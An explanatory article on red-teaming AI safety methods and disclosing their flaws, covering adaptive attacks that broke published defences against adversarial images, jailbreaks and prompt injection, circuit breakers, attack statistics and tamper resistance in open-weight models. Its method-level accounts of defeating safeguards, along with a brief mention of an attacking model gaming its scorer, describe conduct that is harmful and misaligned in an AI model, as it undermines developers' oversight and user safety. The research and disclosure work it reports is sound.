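# Testing AI safety methods and publishing their weaknesses: evidence, disclosure and developers' responses

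## Safety methods, the people who test them and the route to a developer

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system safer. Developers of chatbots and other AI products use safety methods to stop people from getting help with weapons, hacking and other crimes, to label what a model produces, and to check how it works inside. A safeguard is a safety method that a developer has built into a particular model or product to prevent misuse. Outside researchers test both to find the conditions under which they fail, and usually publish the results so that developers will fix the methods or stop relying on them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, led the US government to shut down access to the model days after launch.

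Safety methods act at different stages of an AI system's development and use. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Unlearning is further training that suppresses something a model has learned, such as knowledge of biological hazards. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated text or images that lets software recognise them. Interpretability tools analyse a model's internal computations, for instance to look for signs of deception that do not appear in its answers.

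All of these methods have known weaknesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, attackers still get past refusal training, some attacks defeat filters, unlearning can fail or damage other abilities, people can often strip out watermarks, and interpretability tools rest on assumptions that may not hold. Developers therefore layer several methods, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

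A test of a safety method is relevant to every system that uses it, whereas a test of a model applies only to the version and settings tested, and the developer may replace that model next month. But the results of testing a method are weaker evidence about any particular system. A filter that fails by itself may still be useful as one of four layers, and a product may survive an attack because of a layer that nobody was studying. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accepts evidence from red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn where it is weak) of either all the safeguards together or single components.

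### An invented filter

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for chemistry students. The company adds a safety classifier that checks each message separately before it reaches the chatbot and blocks any that asks how to make explosives. The company announces that the classifier stops 99 per cent of attacks.

The announcement means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be a bored student with ten minutes, or a chemist with a month and a copy of the filter. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker may have access to the whole model, including its internal parameters; to its answers and the probabilities behind them; or only to its answers, as the students do. They also allow their attacker a large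 computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, however much computation it takes to break.

Suppose the 99 per cent came from 200 attack messages that the company found online, of which the filter blocked 198. The attack success rate is 1 per cent. This is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks collected without regard to the defence. An outside tester then learns that the filter reads messages one at a time, and spreads each forbidden question over several innocent-looking messages. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester gets answers to 40 of 50 forbidden questions, a success rate of 80 per cent. The company's figure was accurate, but it covered only old attacks on other systems. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap when they retested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported success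 rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

The success rate also depends on whether the tester counts questions or attempts. If the tester needed 400 attempts to get those 40 answers, the attack worked on 80 per cent of questions but only 10 per cent of attempts. If each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success and attempts do not influence one another, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. Real attackers learn as they go, so the true figure may well be higher. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time within ten tries when they use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model will read. A developer could report a much lower rate for the same safeguard by counting single attempts.

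A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. One reusable wording that worked on 45 of the tester's 50 questions, with only the question swapped in, would be an example. A universal jailbreak matters more than a one-off success because the finder can give it to people with no jailbreaking skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in research by one of them, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

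The company could reduce all these rates to zero by blocking every message. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. In this case, a false positive would be blocking a student who asks why a fertiliser is a fire risk.

One working attack refutes the claim that the filter stops attacks of that kind, but even a hundred failed attacks show only that those testers did not find a way through with the time and access they had.

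### From a claim to a changed deployment

The route begins with a specific claim, because a test can't refute a vague one. UK AISI asks developers to turn a rule about what users may not do into a requirement that safeguards must meet, and to state which attackers and assumptions it covers. It then asks them to describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether all of this justifies the claim. For the chemistry chatbot, the requirement might be that no student who sees only its replies can get bomb-making instructions out of it in a day of trying.

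Next, outsiders test the method. If they find a flaw, they report it privately to the developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want such a report to identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, name the policy it violates and state how often the bad output appears. The developer responds, and then someone publishes the findings.

Many findings skip a step on the route to a developer. If a method exists only in an academic paper, no deployed system needs protecting, so its critics can publish at once. Some jailbreakers post on social media before they tell anyone else. Others have no reporting channel to use. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors offered none.

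A developer who does receive a report has eight broad options and can combine them.

| Response | What it would mean for the chemistry chatbot |
|---|---|
| Abandon the method | Remove the filter and protect the chatbot some other way |
| Patch it | Retrain the filter on examples of the split-up questions |
| Add layers | Put a second classifier on the chatbot's answers |
| Narrow the claim | Say that the filter stops only single-message requests |
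| Restrict access | Admit only students whom a school has vouched for |
| Delay release | Hold the next version until the filter can read whole conversations |
| Dispute the finding | Argue that the answers are in any textbook |
| Ignore it | Leave the report unanswered |

Narrowing the claim does not change the product, though it may be the honest course when no repair exists. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) expected that developers who could not fully repair a model would often leave it online with a known weakness and try to limit the damage.

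Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful that developers can fix weaknesses, but less hopeful that they are willing to. In their experience, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but they dispute its severity, set their own timetable and make no commitments. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both submit such findings and are campaigning for a new reporting system, so their account is good evidence that developers dispute and ignore reports, but weak evidence of how often they do so.

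### Who does the testing

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, ranks testers by their independence from the developer. A company's own staff are first-party testers, contractors are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party. Third-party testers are far more numerous, cover subjects that the company's staff do not know, and have no employer or client to protect, though they do have interests of their own.

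Academics can publish a paper when they break someone else's defence. Failed attacks are harder to publish, so the literature probably over-represents methods that fail. The academics who invent a defence are the first to test it, and because they want it to hold, they have little reason to look for the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues blame weak testing for the misleading results they overturned.

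Non-profits such as FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, show their usefulness to funders and developers by finding flaws. FAR.AI also tests models before release for many of the companies it might criticise, and this work depends on their goodwill. Government institutes test to inform officials. UK AISI examines safeguards before and after release. If it finds no flaws, that result also has some value to the developer, as long as readers consider how much time and access the testers had.

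Rival companies have an obvious motive to embarrass one another, but their methods often share the same flaws. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together on *The Attacker Moves Second*, alongside academics from ETH Zürich and Northeastern University. Independent jailbreakers may want attention, or money from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a warning from Anthropic that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder may sell a flaw to criminals. Independent testers also take the most personal risk, because probing for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans, would remove some of that risk.

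Developers benefit when testers find no flaws. Companies advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, and they commonly grade the severity of incoming reports themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive, since a written record of a known flaw could later help someone who sues the developer.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and the 90-day deadline

Software companies and security researchers argued for decades over what someone who finds a flaw should do with it. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the dispute back to an 1853 treatise on locks, whose author held that openly debating a lock's quality served the public. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a Cornell student, infected several thousand computers through weaknesses that were already known. According to O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process*, the CERT Coordination Center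 (CERT/CC), now at Carnegie Mellon University, opened that year in response. It has collected reports of flaws and coordinated their disclosure ever since.

Some security specialists preferred to keep flaws among themselves. Zardoz, a closed mailing list that began in 1989, sent news of bugs to selected members, who disagreed about whether even they should see the details. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish everything as soon as possible, to let users protect themselves and to put pressure on vendors. Secrecy left vendors free to do nothing, but full disclosure could help attackers. According to Duo, the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a database flaw at a 2002 conference and later realised that the makers of the Slammer worm, which reached 75,000 victims within minutes, might have used it as a template.

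The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, called the embargo. People then argued over who should set the embargo's length. RFPolicy, an influential policy from 2000, gave vendors five working days to reply to the finder. Microsoft's version, from 2010, favoured publishing alongside the vendor's update.

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains why it sets disclosure deadlines in a policy page last updated in 2025. Its researchers had spent over a decade reporting flaws to vendors without a deadline; many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team, which Google set up in 2014, gave every vendor 90 days. In January 2015 it published flaws in Microsoft and Apple products before either company had patched them, as Lemos (2015) recounts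 in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. By July 2025, vendors had patched 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws within the deadline or a short grace period, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch. That figure shows the deadline was feasible. The team also found that one vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years, which is better evidence that the deadline changed behaviour.

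Others copied the rule, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the industry has largely converged on 90 days, though CERT/CC's default is 45. The usual period is now getting shorter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after a report whether or not a fix exists, and would cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally allow 30 days for the more serious flaws it finds in other people's software and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Both organizations say they are making the change because AI models now find bugs so readily that someone else, possibly a criminal, is likely to find the same flaw before a long embargo ends.

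### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

A programmer can often trace a software bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observes that its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, even when they are easy to exploit. The same request may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model therefore has no distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states, so a report has to state how often an attack succeeds, whereas a software report could demonstrate the bug. People may also disagree about whether there is a flaw at all. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system, who may be attacking the system or may just be wearing them because it is sunny.

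AI flaws also often affect multiple vendors. Longpre and Appel note that similar systems often share weaknesses. Reporting a flaw to one company leaves the others exposed, but reporting it to all of them means more people could leak it. Software security has faced this problem, notably with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero treated them as a rare exception and let the embargo run to 216 days. In a post covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, researchers at UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed transferable attacks among the open questions for AI, along with how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

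Musser and colleagues warn that patching a weakness may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and may not be feasible at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object when companies cite such difficulties to turn reports away, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible, since the chemistry company could quickly retrain its filter against split-up questions and still have no assurance that it would stop the next trick.

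A deadline that runs "until the fix" therefore has no clear end for an AI flaw. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero and software vendors often had to negotiate over whether a bug was fixed, and under the new policy publication no longer depends on that. AI researchers could borrow the rule, but the argument for it applies less well to AI. Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that each is typically one link in a longer chain, so an attacker still has a good deal of skilled work to do, whereas a universal jailbreak may be ready to use as it stands.

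## Attacks designed to defeat a published defence

Researchers call a safety method a defence if it is meant to withstand attackers. In a re-evaluation, researchers other than the inventors build adaptive attacks on a defence that has already passed the inventors' tests, to see how much of the claimed protection remains.

Unless the inventors have released their code, the testers first rebuild the defence, which can take most of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team behind one well-known re-evaluation spent five times longer rebuilding defences than attacking them. The testers then work out why earlier attacks failed. The defence may have removed a weakness, or it may only have disrupted the particular attack its inventors tried. If the protection depends on something an attacker could avoid or imitate, the testers design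 an attack that does so.

Researchers who attack a published defence report the result under the inventors' own threat model. Suppose the inventors of a defence for image classifiers claim only that it withstands changes to an image up to a certain size. Carlini and colleagues say that fooling the classifier with a larger change may be useful research but does not break the defence, because nobody claimed the defence would stop it.

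The attacker in these tests normally knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering, which holds that a system should stay safe even if everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key, that its owner can easily replace. Random testing is a poor substitute for a determined attacker, who searches for the inputs that make a system fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

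### Image classifiers from 2016 to 2020

Researchers worked out this routine on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Given a picture x, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that is within a distance ε of x and that the classifier mislabels. One common limit lets each pixel change by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels, which leaves the two pictures looking identical to a person.

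Attackers usually find x′ by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error. They change the image slightly in that direction, recalculate the gradient, and repeat until the classifier's label changes.

Papernot, McDaniel and several colleagues invented defensive distillation as an early defence against adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes how it works. A classifier's last step turns a raw score zᵢ for each label into a probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where T is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The inventors trained one network at a high temperature, used its probabilities as labels to train a second at the same temperature, and then ran the second at T = 1. On handwritten digits, the success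 rate of the attack they tested fell from 97 per cent to 0.45 per cent.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why an earlier attack on distilled networks had failed. Training had divided the raw scores by 100, so the network learned to make them about 100 times larger. The earlier attack treated every change in a raw score as equally important, a shortcut that worked tolerably with ordinary scores but failed when they were inflated. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down before calculating the gradient and made two other small changes. Their attack then succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images while altering fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation appeared to add no protection. The comparison is rough, however, because they had tuned the attack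 for distilled networks.

Within days, on 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel published further results showing that distillation cut the success rate of a different attack, the fast gradient sign method, from 88 per cent to under 1.5 per cent. They did not mention the break in their report. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step along the gradient, and Carlini and colleagues later warned that its designers never intended it as a strong test, so the new figures were weak evidence for the defence. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

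Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same error in seven of nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The inventors of all nine had argued that their defences withstood an attacker with full access to the model. The seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before but makes the gradient useless to an attacker trying to work out how to alter an input.

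Some of the seven defences inserted a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others altered each picture at random, which made any single measurement of the gradient misleading. Others used such a long computation that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth approximation, averaged the gradient over many random draws, or reformulated the problem to avoid the long computation. They defeated six defences completely and one partly. The team behind one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". That defence had kept 32.8 per cent accuracy under the team's own best attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero.

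Another of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, in which a model practises on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent. A model with adversarial training alone kept about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. The model with the encoding had practised against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

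The inventors could have noticed the problem in their own tests, where an attack prepared on a different model did more damage than the attack with full access. More knowledge should help an attacker, so this is a warning sign that the full-access attack is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list other signs: a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses, larger permitted changes do not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes fail to bring it to 100 per cent.

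Both defences that survived were forms of adversarial training. The better one kept only 47 per cent accuracy, but its inventors had tested it properly and their claims held.

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist in 2019. Among other things, the inventors of a defence should state a threat model, attack the whole defence, not just part of it, check that doubling the length of an attack does not make it more successful, report accuracy on ordinary pictures, and release the code and the trained model. They warned that a useless defence could pass every item.

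In 2017 almost no researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all 13 recent defences they examined. They chose one example of each idea from leading conferences and reported every result, so they did not simply pick the weakest. Many of the teams behind these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the teams had tried. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publishing, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

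Adversarial training still works to a limited extent. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use altered images, describes its drawbacks: it becomes impractical for large models, does not protect against kinds of alteration the model was not trained on, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that of image classifiers a decade earlier. Their October 2025 study, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

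| Family | Defence | How it is meant to work | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction that software has optimised to prevent harmful answers | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the internal patterns behind harmful answers | – | 100% |
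| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data | – | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for models that use tools | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or as an attack | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Same | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Same, with different training data | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
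| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the text | Near zero | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters are the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded in tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other defences faced different tests, so the table is not a ranking of the 12. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

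Each automated attacker repeatedly proposed pieces of text, scored the defended system's responses and kept the best candidates. In one version, a language model without safety training proposed the attacks, and the researchers kept training it on the scores its attacks received. In another, a model rewrote the most promising attacks from a growing collection, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, because gradients guide small changes, and a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

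They also recruited more than 500 people for an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote text for an AI agent to read and watched what it did. In each of the 29 scenarios used to compare people with the 800-query search, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison somewhat favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

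Some of these attacks would have worked without any defence, so the undefended rate matters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 100 per cent, and the two prompting defences barely changed it. PIGuard lowered it to 71 per cent, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent. The choice of model made as much difference as the choice of defence. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search would have broken that combination too, but they did not run one.

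MELON illustrates Kerckhoffs' principle. It depends on a hidden instruction that the attacker supposedly does not know, but that is hard to replace once a paper has published it. Against Meta's Llama 3.3, the search reached a 76 per cent success rate without any information about the defence, and 95 per cent once the attacker knew how it worked.

Given these results, inventors should spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since they know them best, and should release them in a form that other people can easily attack. Companies should give their human testers full details of the defences. Resistance to an automated attack should not be treated as proof that a defence works, and a person should check the attacks that appear to succeed, because automated judges make mistakes. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to score well by repeating a phrase, which exploited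 the scoring and revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A smaller study had reached a similar result seven months earlier with a different method. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, using two small models that anyone can download. Their attacker had full access to both the model and the defence and used gradients to construct strings of text. Every defence failed more than half the time, including one that had earlier reduced the success rate of attacks on one of the models from 56 to 12 per cent.

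Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker can get around all eight defences, but not that the defences were worthless. They compare their optimised attacks on defended agents with ordinary attacks on undefended ones, so some of the increase may come from the better attack. They also did not measure how the defences affected normal use. Both studies included the Protect AI filter, whose detection rate Zhan and colleagues cut from 61 per cent to 1 per cent on one agent and 10 per cent on the other. Two teams with different methods and access defeated this filter, so it is unlikely that either result was a fluke.

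### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers have had more outside tests than most language-model defences. They are also a good test of whether a defence can ignore the attack and stop the harmful answer itself.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues argued that refusal training leaves the harmful answer available to anyone who gets past the refusal. A model represents what it is writing as long lists of numbers, and the researchers, from the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, trained the model to scramble those numbers whenever it began a harmful answer. They called the method "attack-agnostic" because, in their view, every successful attack has to lead to the same internal state, however the request is worded.

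When training on a collection of harmful answers, the method penalises any similarity between the direction of the new model's internal numbers and the original model's, until the two are at right angles. On a collection of ordinary conversations, it penalises any distance between the two models' numbers, so that the new model stays useful. In the inventors' tests on a version of Llama 3, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1 per cent to 3.8 per cent, while scores on general ability hardly changed. Gray Swan's staff also combined circuit breakers with related techniques in a model called Cygnet, for which the average was 0.8 per cent.

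Outsiders began testing within days of the code's release. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an early post about the method, reported that the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts had risen from 4 per cent to 38.5 per cent. These prompts were designed to look suspicious, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals. The increase did not show up in the general-ability scores.

Attack results varied widely. *AmpleGCG-Plus*, a 2024 paper about software that generates nonsense strings, describes an attack that beat circuit breakers on none of its 100 test requests and on only 10 of a larger set of 520. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested attacks spread over a conversation, and an automated judge scored 54.2 per cent of them as successful, only slightly below the rate for the original model. The judge made errors, although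 the researchers confirmed five successes by hand. Nasr and colleagues then reached 100 per cent with their retrained attacker.

The later studies suggest that the "attack-agnostic" argument wrongly assumes that a harmful answer always produces the internal state that the training scrambles. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found circuit breakers useful against attacks that force the model's answer into a fixed format, but not when an attacker combined these with a misleading request. According to the paper, the misleading request kept the recognisable harmful state from forming, so the defence was not triggered. The training had covered only some of the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, and attackers found others.

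There was also a dispute about the threat model. In one of the inventors' tests, the attacker could change the numbers that the model receives in place of words, and the attack succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time. Such an attacker has almost unlimited freedom, so a low success rate suggests a fault in the attack, according to the rule that Athalye and colleagues proposed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites in passing earlier work which reported that stronger attacks of this type broke circuit breakers.

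Zou and colleagues had already called this "an unrealistically strong threat model" in the original paper. That description is reasonable for a chatbot that people can reach only through a website, but less so for an open-weight model. The same paper also cites the low success rate as evidence of how the defence would fare in the worst case.

Researchers still use circuit breakers. *Reference-Grafting* describes experiments in which circuit breakers defeated several techniques for recovering an ability that the researchers had deliberately locked away in a model. When the researchers removed the component that did the scrambling, the model returned to its earlier locked state, with the ability still present. Zou and colleagues had presented circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but it would have been more accurate to say that they block access to it.

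### How small chances add up

Attackers can usually try again, so a defence that stops 99 of 100 attempts may still be weak. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this is about 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and an attacker who sends the same message 300 times to a model that always gives the same reply has in effect made one attempt. A company may also suspend the account after 20 messages.

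*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out a separate problem with average success rates, which can hide differences between requests. Suppose that half of all harmful requests succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never succeed, giving an average of 1 per cent. After 300 attempts at each request, an attacker will have succeeded with about 50 per cent of them, compared with about 95 per cent if every request had a 1 per cent success rate.

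Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a mistake by the judge will be counted as a successful attack. If an automated judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as successful attacks, a perfectly secure model has a 95 per cent chance of appearing to fail at least once in 300 attempts. A tester who keeps the best result from many attempts therefore needs to read it to check that the attack worked.

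### What a broken defence is still worth

Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially limiting an attacker's time or computing power proves little, though many developers would object that nobody faces an attacker with unlimited amounts of both. For example, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more secure than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say the same of any defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips.

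Their figures are also evidence against part of the objection. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. A patient amateur could send that many in an afternoon. The objection applies more strongly to tests such as those of Zhan and colleagues, whose attacker had access to the internals of the model and the defence.

A defence that eventually fails can also be worth having if it forces attackers to make more attempts. In the human competition, 11.1 per cent of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent succeeded with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who wanted a 95 per cent chance of success would need about 26 submissions without MELON and about 750 with it. The extra attempts give a company that watches for suspicious accounts more chances to notice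 the attacker.

But the benefit was inconsistent. With one setting of GPT-5, submissions succeeded slightly more often when MELON was on. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent of the time with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much, and more probably different people tried the two versions or put in different amounts of effort. The MELON figures could be misleading for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer among several because they are inexpensive and stop unskilled attackers.

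Language-model defences are also harder to evaluate than image defences, because people can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Zhan and colleagues note that prompt injection is easier to score than a jailbreak, because the agent either carries out the forbidden action or does not. Good attacks on language models are harder to find too. One standard gradient method uses 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and skilled people often do better by trial and error. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li have tried to make adaptive testing routine with a benchmark in which a language model attacks, reads the response and changes its approach. Its first attempt succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time, so a benchmark that allowed only one attempt would make almost any defence look excellent.

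Testers can confirm that an attack on a language model worked by reading the model's answer. But a failed attack is weaker evidence that a defence works for a language model than for an image classifier, because the testers are less likely to have found the best attack.

Some defences avoid the problem by not relying on a model to recognise an attack. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, an AI agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The 12 broken defences are therefore not a fair sample of those available, and they also do not include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Several of these researchers helped to design CaMeL, so they have some interest in its reputation,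 but they openly acknowledge that an agent that has to plan everything in advance can do fewer kinds of task.

*False Floors* (2026) shows why a defence's perfect score needs cautious reading. Its experiments planted malicious instructions in add-ons for AI agents. The attack succeeded in 47 per cent of comparable runs without protection. It failed in all 130 runs under four protective settings, one of which cut off network access. Taken at face value, this result would put the true success rate below about 3 per cent. But a single automated judge scored the runs, and nobody verified that the software had enforced the settings. In most of the protected runs, the agent also carried out its work differently from the way it did in the unprotected ones. Only 10 protected runs allowed a like-for-like comparison, and 10 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31 per cent.

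## Tests of safeguards in models with downloadable weights

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker could only choose what a model read. With an open-weight model, the attacker has the model itself, because anyone can download its learned parameters (weights). A safety classifier is a separate program, so someone who downloads the model can run it without one. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but the downloader can undo it by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) states that refusal training fails after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

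The developer cannot see any of this, has no account to suspend, and cannot recall the model, because the copies are on other people's computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add protections or revoke access once it had released the two models. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service face some of the same attacks, but they can monitor how customers use the service.

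A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the weights and survive tampering, meaning deliberate changes to those weights. No safeguard can survive an attacker with unlimited money, who could train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare these safeguards to burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and anyone claiming tamper resistance likewise needs to name the attacker's tools and budget.

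### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Unlearning looked promising for open-weight models because an attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model no longer has. The developer collects a forget set of text on the subject to suppress and a retain set of text on subjects to keep. The simplest method trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) expresses this as minimising −L(forget) + αL(retain), where L is the model's prediction error on each set and α is the weight given to the retain set. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal numbers when it processes hazardous text and preserves them when it processes other text, much as circuit breakers do.

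Other methods leave the weights unchanged and work while the model runs, for example by changing its input or the numbers it computes internally. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 unlearning methods in AI agents, notes that these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. They give little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can switch them off.

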